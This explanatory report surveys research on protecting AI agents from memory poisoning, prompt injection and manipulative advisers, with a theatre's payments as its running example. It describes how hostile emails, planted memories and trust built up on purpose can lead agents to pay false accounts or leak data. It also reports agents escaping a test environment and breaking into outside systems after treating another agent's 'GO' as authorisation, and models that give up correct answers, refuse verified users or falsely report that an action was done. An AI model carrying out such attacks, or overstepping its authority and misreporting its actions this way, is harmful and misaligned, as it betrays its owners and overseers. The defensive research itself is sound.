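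danger = type × (1 − origin)

The type is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin is 1 for a statement by the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. A stranger's instruction scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, above the limit of 0.6, so the software rejects it. The timber merchant's false account would score only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if the model classed it as contact information. The software would then save it if the model considered it useful enough.

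The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist that includes whether a memory could redirect messages or allow unauthorised actions. A second model then checks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. With three of the four models tested, this setting let an average of 15% of hostile memories into storage. With Llama 3.1 8B, which applied the checklist poorly, it let in 77%.

With the retrieval check added, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama, compared with about 60% across all models without a defence. Accuracy fell only slightly. For one memory system, answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the correct ones, and the score fell by at most 0.04. AM-Sentry also needs extra model calls, and Torres and colleagues chose its weights by intuition.

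*MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes software designed to avoid those extra calls. It compares a model's internal state when it first reads the user's request with its state after reading each retrieved memory. A small classifier, trained on examples of attacks, removes memories that seem to pull the agent away from the request. The table shows the paper's results on a set of reasoning questions, averaged over four models.

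| Defence | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success in the agent's reasoning | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 72.8% | 23.1 |
| A model audits each memory | 33.1% | 40.5% | 29.1 |
| A-MemGuard | 30.5% | 61.2% | 78.1 |
| MIND | 19.6% | 33.9% | 23.1 |

MIND halved the attack's success in the agent's reasoning and took almost no extra time, but about a third of attacks still worked at that stage. In a separate test with MINJA, the attack that uses ordinary questions, MIND cut the rate of successful injections from 49.7% to 4.3%. The model that audits memories did better, averaging 1.2%. MIND also needs access to a model's internal state, so Liu and colleagues used a small open model as a stand-in for closed models such as GPT-4o-mini.

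A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that different memories lead to and removes memories whose reasoning disagrees with the rest. The *Systematic Survey* reports that it stops over 95% of attacks and slows the system by about 15%. Liu and colleagues got much worse results, with the time per task more than tripling and most attacks still working at the reasoning stage. The two sets of results may come from different attacks and tasks, so neither shows how A-MemGuard would perform elsewhere.

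Detectors built for prompt injection are a poor substitute for memory screening, even after retraining. When Dash and colleagues retrained the detector PIGuard on memory attacks, the share of attacks it caught rose from 38.3% to 47.7%, but the share of harmless texts it flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 5.3%. Another detector, DataFilter, caught 23% of attacks and flagged 53% of harmless texts.

A filter also has to check the right part of the system. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports an attack that saved a false rule to memory in all 2,520 runs, whichever defence was in use. None of the defences checked the tool that saved memories. The tool's description included an instruction to save organisational rules, and the hostile document was written to look like such a rule.

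### Keeping instructions and data apart

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, limits what hostile text can do rather than trying to detect it. One model reads only the owner's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the information the program needs from the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

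Hostile text therefore can't add a step to the plan. It can change only the value that the second model extracts, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. In the theatre, a stranger's email could not make the agent send out the cast's telephone numbers while paying a bill, but it could supply a false account number. To stop that, CaMeL needs a separate policy, such as requiring payment account numbers to come from the accounts system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this kind of separation mathematically and proves limits on how a change in untrusted input can affect the result.

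*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data one label for how far to trust it and another for how secret it is. Untrusted text in the agent's context can restrict what the agent may do next, so FIDES hides such text in variables, which the agent can pass on without reading. When the agent needs information from a variable, a separate model without tools extracts it in a fixed format.

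FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when suitable policies were on, but practical attacks still succeeded without them. With the policies on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Its extra components lowered task completion by 6.3% when the policies were off.

The separation can fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to summarise job applications and send the summary to a colleague. A hostile instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

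A summary saved in memory can create the same problem if a later session trusts it. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem between agents by sending instructions and data separately and using software to keep tool output out of the instructions. Louck's labels serve a similar purpose between sessions.

In their tests across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The protected agents had no additional policies, so these figures measure protection against new steps in a plan and are little evidence of how well the agents resist false values.

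The protection made the agents less useful. On a benchmark of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Part of the difficulty is that the first model must plan before seeing any of the data. Better models seem to handle this more easily, so the loss may keep shrinking.

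### Developers' rules on unverified text

Developers also train their models to follow published rules about outside text. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec give quoted text, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email, not as orders.

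These rules protect the theatre better against a stranger's command to pay a new account than against a plain statement that the account has changed. An owner who wants better protection has to say which facts the agent must verify before acting, such as account numbers and changes of address.

Ye and colleagues found that models often judge a text's source by its style. The rules therefore work best with software that keeps the labels and enforces the most important limits itself.

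### When attackers adapt

A defence that works against known attacks may do worse when attackers change them. In one of Louck's studies, a model that judged the wording stopped about 85% of the plain attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It stopped about 56% of disguised attacks and about 42% of attacks that included false claims of confirmation, which attackers had written to defeat Louck's rule rather than the model.

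Torres and colleagues saw a larger drop when they asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection. It detected 85% of hostile messages written as commands, but only 6% of those written as polite requests or statements of fact.

Defences that check for agreement among records have a different weakness. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard fails when an attacker plants enough consistent false records to form a majority. Louck's rule avoids this by ignoring how many untrusted records agree.

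Louck's rule blocked all 4,032 attempts in the study with disguised attacks and false confirmations, but these attackers changed only the text, which does not affect a source label. The study also used text matching to decide whether a value came from an untrusted record, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade the matching by disguising the value. Tracking each value through the software would prevent this, but Louck has not yet built this tracking.

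Torres and colleagues did not test AM-Sentry against attackers who knew about it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their benchmark, even without CaMeL. But they caution that in large-scale tests with adaptive attackers, every leading model examined failed at least some of the time.

An attacker who can't change a label may try to persuade the owner to approve the action. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation tire people and leave them open to manipulation. None of these studies measured how often a busy owner would approve a false account number.

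## Checking what the giver wants

A source label can show that a list of suppliers came from a stranger, but not whether the stranger means well. An agent could try to judge that from how the stranger behaves. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving six recent models an adviser that hid its aims. Harmful advice cut the share of tasks the models solved by 40.6 percentage points, although when asked, the models on average rated it much lower than helpful advice.

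### What a gift proves

A gift is evidence of honesty only if honest people are more likely to give it than deceivers are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact:

odds of honesty after the gift = odds before × P(gift | honest) / P(gift | deceiver)

Suppose 95 of every 100 strangers who email the theatre are honest, so the odds that a sender is honest start at 19 to 1. If 10% of honest strangers and 10% of deceivers send a useful list of suppliers, the ratio of those rates is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1. The list may save the owner an afternoon's work, but it isn't evidence of whether the sender is honest.

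If 40% of deceivers send such a list, because they have more use for the theatre's goodwill, the odds fall to 19 × 0.1 / 0.4, or 4.75 to 1. The chance that the sender is honest drops from 95% to about 83%, so the agent should become more suspicious. The gift counts in the sender's favour only if deceivers give it less often than honest senders do. If only 2% of deceivers sent one, the odds would rise to 95 to 1.

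Deceivers avoid gifts that cost them more than they expect to gain. Someone who wants a free ticket is unlikely to give away $50 worth of timber, but someone hoping to divert a $20,000 payment might. Typing a list takes almost no effort, and claiming to have spent hours on it takes even less, though such claims made models slightly more compliant in the Wharton experiments.

A long series of gifts may be no better evidence of honesty than a single gift. Suppose the agent receives an accurate list every day for thirty days and treats each one as slight evidence of honesty, with a fraction of 1.2. Multiplying the fractions gives 1.2³⁰, or about 237, which would raise the odds to roughly 4,500 to 1. But a deceiver who has decided to win the agent's trust will send all thirty lists. The agent should instead divide the probability that an honest person would send the whole series by the probability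 that a deceiver would, and the result could still be close to 1.

### Competence and benevolence

Psychologists call the ability to judge sources *vigilance*. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues describe it as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide, partly because everyone watches where the others are going.

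On their account, a reliable source must be competent (have true information) and benevolent (intend to share it). Both depend on the subject and the situation. In their example, someone may be a good guide to Japanese prints but less reliable when she is selling one herself. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of trustworthiness, which a deceiver can cultivate. Even trained people find it hard to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour, and an agent reading an email can't observe the sender's behaviour at all.

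In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that three-year-olds already preferred a kind speaker's word to a malicious one's. The ability to recognise a lie from someone who intends to deceive appeared at around four and kept improving for two years. A gift works on the simpler preference for kind speakers, because it makes the giver seem kind.

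Reputation gives people a reason to stay honest. Sperber and colleagues point out that someone who deals with the same people repeatedly may lose more in the long run by misleading them than they gain immediately. A timber merchant who cheats a customer risks losing twenty years of local trade, while a stranger can abandon a new email address after one fraud, so past honesty from that address is a much weaker guarantee.

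### Advice from people who stand to gain

Language models can take a source's motives into account, at least in simple cases. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on models from 2024 and early 2025.

In the first, a model estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in a picture. It then saw another player's number, either as advice or as an answer it had secretly observed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, both changed their estimates more after seeing an answer they had secretly observed. This makes sense, since a rival may give misleading advice but has no reason to falsify an answer they believe to be private. However, with both advice and secretly observed answers, the two models moved further towards the other player's number when they reasoned step by step first.

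The second experiment used recommendations about money, property and medicine. The person recommending ranged from a stranger to a lover and stood to earn between nothing and $1,000. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a mathematical ideal that weighs a speaker's intentions and incentives, the two parts of judging motives set out in *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025). The ideal listener assumes that the speaker weighs two gains:

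value of recommending = b × listener's gain + (1 − b) × speaker's gain

Here b is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. Suppose a bad product would cost the listener $100 and earn the speaker a commission of $50. For a friend with b = 0.8, the total is 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −70, so the friend wouldn't recommend it. For a stranger with b = 0.2, the total is +20, so the stranger would recommend it. The friend's recommendation is therefore better evidence that the product is good. But with a commission of $1,000, even the friend's total is +120, so the listener should discount both recommendations.

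Four large models without built-in reasoning matched this ideal closely, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. OpenAI's two reasoning models scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 did well when it received the advice itself, but motives had almost no effect on its answers when it was helping a user who had received the advice. The second situation is closer to an agent's normal work.

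In the third experiment, the researchers took 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos and removed the product names. They asked three models to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. The product ratings had almost no correlation (about zero to 0.19) with what the ideal listener would conclude from the models' other two ratings.

Part of this drop may come from the choice of material, because the speakers in the second experiment ranged from lovers who were unpaid to strangers who were highly paid, while all 300 sponsors had paid for their messages. If the models gave most channels similar ratings for trust and incentives, the correlations would be low even for a fairly vigilant model. Distraction probably contributed too, because the models did better on the shortest quarter of the messages than on the longest quarter.

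A sentence asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised every correlation, but the highest was only 0.31. An agent may therefore need a reminder to consider motives even when the text makes it obvious that someone is selling something. Wu and colleagues also note that human manipulators get around vigilance by appealing to reciprocity and building relationships. Their experiments didn't test either tactic on models.

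### An adviser with a hidden aim

Robinson and colleagues tested newer models on tasks where bad advice led to a bad action. They were responding partly to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By their account, one agent had ruled out harming outside systems but reversed that decision after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline on a shared message board, which the first agent treated as authorisation.

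The experiment had 24 tasks of three kinds. In Web Navigation, the agent had to follow links between websites to find a safe download of a pirated game without landing on a page with a virus. In Online Commerce, it had to choose the best of four listings for an item and avoid a scam. In Code Merging, it had to choose which of four proposed changes fixed a security flaw. The websites and listings were based on real ones, and the agents saw them only as text.

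The adviser, OpenAI's GPT-5, had the right answer to every task. It had secret instructions to either help the agent or steer it away from the best choice, sometimes towards the worst one. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser. The six models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Task | Number of tasks | Solved with no adviser | Solved with harmful advice | Solved with helpful advice |
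|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Navigation | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online Commerce | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code Merging | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average of the three | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Harmful advice lowered the average by 40.6 points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. All six models did worse with harmful advice, with losses ranging from 27.8 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 48.3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Results for one model on one type of task are much less certain. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 fell by 75 points in Web Navigation, but there were only four tasks, and it went from solving three to solving none.

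The researchers conclude that skill at a task is largely separate from resistance to bad advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the correlation between the two was 0.28, which was not statistically significant. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and 0.66, so skill may still help a good deal.

An adviser that knows every answer can deceive unusually well. A real fraudster may not know which of four code changes is safe, and so would sometimes give bad advice that is easy to dismiss. But a fraudster who wrote one of the changes would know what was wrong with it.

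### What the models could tell when asked

Robinson and colleagues tested whether the models followed harmful advice because they couldn't see that it was harmful. They asked the models to rate each advised action from −1, completely against the goal, to +1, the best possible step. Harmful advice averaged −0.473 and helpful advice +0.537, and every model rated helpful advice significantly higher.

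The researchers attribute the failures to naive trust in the adviser. Like the Wharton researchers, they suspect that training on human ratings may be partly responsible. The models' own ratings show that they had useful information they often failed to act on, but don't establish why. A model might have nothing resembling trust and just not evaluate advice unless a prompt asks it to.

The averages also hide some poor judgements. Claude Opus 4.8 rated harmful advice −0.165 on average, close to neutral. In Web Navigation, the models rated even helpful moves +0.049 on average, probably because nearly every site in the task looked dangerous. A defence that relies on these ratings will do badly where the ratings are poor.

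### The vigilance harness

Robinson and colleagues built such a defence, called a vigilance harness. It is software that asks the model three questions in separate contexts, so that the adviser's persuasive wording affects only one of the answers:

1. What action does the adviser recommend?
2. How good is that action, from −1 to +1? The model doesn't see the advice here, only the action.
3. What would the model do without any advice?

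The software then updates λ, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how useful the adviser is. With v as the rating from the second question, it calculates how well that rating fits a helpful adviser and a harmful one:

h = (1 + v) / 2 for a helpful adviser, and 1 − h for a harmful one

Bayes' rule combines this with the current λ to give a new probability, p, that the adviser is helpful:

p = hλ / (hλ + (1 − h)(1 − λ))

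The software moves λ only part of the way towards p. The size of the step depends on a constant, α, and on how far the rating is from neutral:

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (p − λ)

Finally, it scores each possible action. The agent's own choice gets τ points, where τ is an estimate of how often the agent succeeds without advice. The adviser's choice gets points equal to the new λ. If the two choices differ, the agent follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ.

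Robinson and colleagues set α to 0.5 and made both kinds of adviser equally likely at the start, which makes λ 0.5. They compared the harness with a short written warning that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if the agent believed it was correct.

| Protection | Solved with harmful advice | Solved with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
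| Written warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness recovered 36.4 points under harmful advice, about twice the warning's 18.1. It lost 17.2 points under helpful advice, and the warning lost 15.6. In Code Merging, the harness improved results under harmful advice by 22.5 points, while the warning improved them by less than one. The harness generated more text for each action. It also leaves a record of the ratings, so an owner can see why the agent accepted or rejected a suggestion.

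An agent that ignored every adviser would solve 71.2% of the tasks, which is close to what the harness achieved with either kind of advice. Going by the averages, the harness is the best of these options only when between about 61% and 68% of advisers are helpful. Below that range, ignoring all advisers works better, and above it, an unprotected agent does better. These limits are rough because the experiment had only 24 tasks.

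### Why the setting of τ matters

Much of the harness's caution comes from τ. In Online Commerce and Code Merging, the agent makes only one decision, so it updates λ once. λ starts at 0.5 and the equations simplify to 0.5 + v²/4 for a positive rating and 0.5 − v²/4 for a negative one, so the updated λ must lie between 0.25 and 0.75.

With τ at 0.2, the agent should therefore follow every suggestion, and it did. It solved none of these tasks with harmful advice and all of them with helpful advice. With τ at 0.8, the equations make it ignore every suggestion, and it solved about as many tasks as it did with no adviser. With τ at 0.7, it follows a suggestion only if it rates the action above about 0.89, so it rejects a lot of good advice.

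With τ set to 0.5, the harness simply follows advice on these tasks if its rating is positive. This rule averaged 57% across the two tasks with harmful advice and 97% with helpful advice, compared with 31% and 95% for an unprotected agent. It failed in Web Navigation, where the models gave many good moves low ratings. The agent solved only 33% of tasks there with helpful advice, compared with 79% with no adviser.

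The supplementary test gave similar results. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, models rated harmful moves less accurately, and the written warning worked better than the harness.

### Trust built up on purpose

In these experiments, the adviser kept the same aim throughout a task. A patient deceiver would give good advice first and harmful advice later. Robinson and colleagues did not test this, so we calculated the following figures ourselves from their equations.

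In this example, α is 0.5, τ is 0.7 and λ starts at 0.5. The adviser gives four helpful suggestions, each rated 0.537, the average for helpful advice in the experiment. These raise λ to 0.572, 0.638, 0.696 and then about 0.746, which is above τ. The table shows what happens when the next suggestion is harmful.

| Helpful suggestions so far | λ before the harmful one | Rating of the harmful one | λ afterwards | Does the agent follow it? |
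|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.746 | −0.473 | 0.691 | No |
| 4 | 0.746 | −0.2 | 0.738 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.789 | −0.473 | 0.738 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.921 | −0.8 | 0.778 | Yes |

After four helpful suggestions, the agent follows any advice it rates above about −0.44, so it narrowly rejects harmful advice of average obviousness. It would follow harmful advice with the average rating given by either Claude Opus 4.8 (−0.165) or GPT-5.6 Terra (−0.393). After a fifth helpful suggestion, it also follows advice rated −0.473, and after ten it follows advice rated −0.8, close to the worst possible score.

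This happens because the rating of the current suggestion affects the decision only by changing λ, so a long record of good advice can outweigh the agent's own judgement that the latest suggestion is terrible. Each helpful suggestion also counts as new evidence about the adviser, although a deceiver building trust would make all of them. An adviser can earn credit for suggesting what the agent was going to do anyway, because λ depends on how good the action is, not on whether the advice improved the agent's choice.

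A developer could add a rule that the agent never follows advice with a negative rating. This would block every harmful suggestion in the table, but it would not block a harmful suggestion that the model mistakenly rates above zero. Based on the published results, λ appears to reset with each task, which limits how much trust an adviser can build. Saving λ in persistent memory would remove this limit and give attackers another record to manipulate.

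A good record should count for less as the possible loss grows. Suppose the theatre's agent has worked out that a helpful stranger is 99% likely to be honest, and the stranger asks it to send $20,000 to a new account. A 1% chance of losing $20,000 is an expected loss of $200, far more than a telephone call to the merchant would cost. The same 1% chance of dishonesty would hardly matter if the stranger were recommending a brand of paint.

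An agent can reasonably pay more attention to a source that has helped it before, or try the source's advice on something the owner can easily undo. But however helpful the source has been, making payments, sharing private information or changing who controls the agent should require a check that the source can't influence, such as the owner's approval or a second trusted source. This also gives a deceiver less reason to build trust, because a month of favours no longer leads to a payment.

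### Correction and manipulation

Vigilance also requires an agent to accept legitimate corrections. A customer who tells the theatre's agent that it has the wrong account number may be trying to steal a payment, or may be right. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi et al., 2026) tested whether seven models could respond differently in the two cases.

The researchers first asked each model exam questions and kept the ones it answered consistently, whether right or wrong. A simulated user then disputed the answer, pushing a wrong answer if the model was right and the correct one if it was wrong. The wording was the same in both cases. Users simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated themselves or cited a textbook, without giving any argument. The model could not look up the textbook, which was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

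The researchers separated two things that a simple rate of giving in would combine. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how much more readily a model gives in when the user is right. *Bias*, written c, measures its general reluctance to give in, with negative values for a model that yields easily:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of conversations with a user who is right in which the model gives in, and F is the same share for users who are wrong. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave in to 60.8% of those who were right and 6.7% of those who were wrong. Those shares convert to 0.27 and −1.50, which makes d′ about 1.8 and c about 0.6. A model that gave in less often to both groups would have a higher c, but not necessarily a higher d′.

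In a second study, the same models worked as customer-support agents. A user asked to change the email address on an account, and company policy allowed this only after a system note confirmed the user's identity. The last column below covers conversations in which the user had failed or not taken the identity check.

| Model | Gave up a right answer, plain disagreement | Gave up a right answer, invented textbook | Corrected a wrong answer, real textbook | Changed the address without valid verification |
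|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8% | 14.0% | 69.7% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% | 14.0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 97.3% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7% | 78.0% | 86.4% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.5% | 80.7% | 90.5% | 1.3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74.0% | 74.0% | 85.9% | 8.0% |

Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling correction from manipulation, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 for every kind of pressure. Llama corrected nearly all its errors, but only because it gave in to almost everyone.

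Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give in than plain disagreement did, and made four of them worse at telling the two cases apart. DeepSeek gave in slightly more often to invented books than to real ones, though that difference could be due to chance. Stronger wording had little effect, and the GPT-6 models gave in less often as it got stronger. Repeating a bare claim worked better on those models. GPT-6 Luna gave up a right answer in about a quarter of conversations where the user repeated "No" and the wrong answer up to five times.

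The textbooks resemble a gift of documents, since the user supplies something that looks like evidence. An agent with a library search could have found that some of the books didn't exist. The study can't show how much this would help, because it included no real books cited in support of false claims.

Basta and colleagues also gave models a detailed instruction to treat claims of expertise or repeated demands as a reason to check an answer again, and to change it only if the check or a sound argument supported the change. When users claimed expertise, Llama gave up 11% of its right answers, down from 97%, but it also corrected only 38% of its wrong answers, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna became less likely to give in to anyone, but no better at telling who was right. Ministral 3 3B barely changed.

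The written warning in Robinson and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect. In both studies, telling a model to be careful mostly made it accept less from everyone.

The models did better when asked to change an email address. DeepSeek and Llama very often abandoned correct answers to exam questions, but neither ever changed an address without valid verification, and both made the change for at least 98% of verified users. This is probably because the support agents had a clear rule and a system note to decide by, whereas a disputed exam question left the models to decide whom to believe.

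The rule didn't protect every model. Ministral 3 3B broke it mainly when users claimed authority. Ministral 3 8B rarely broke it, but refused about half of the verified users and falsely told another fifth that it had changed the address. The other five models had perfect scores, but all the scenarios came from one template, so these models may not do as well with more complicated policies.

The system note also arrived inside the user's first message. None of the simulated users typed a false note saying that verification had succeeded, which a real attacker would probably try. Since models often judge a text's source by its style, the software should send the note through a channel that users can't write to, and should itself block any change to the address until verification has succeeded.
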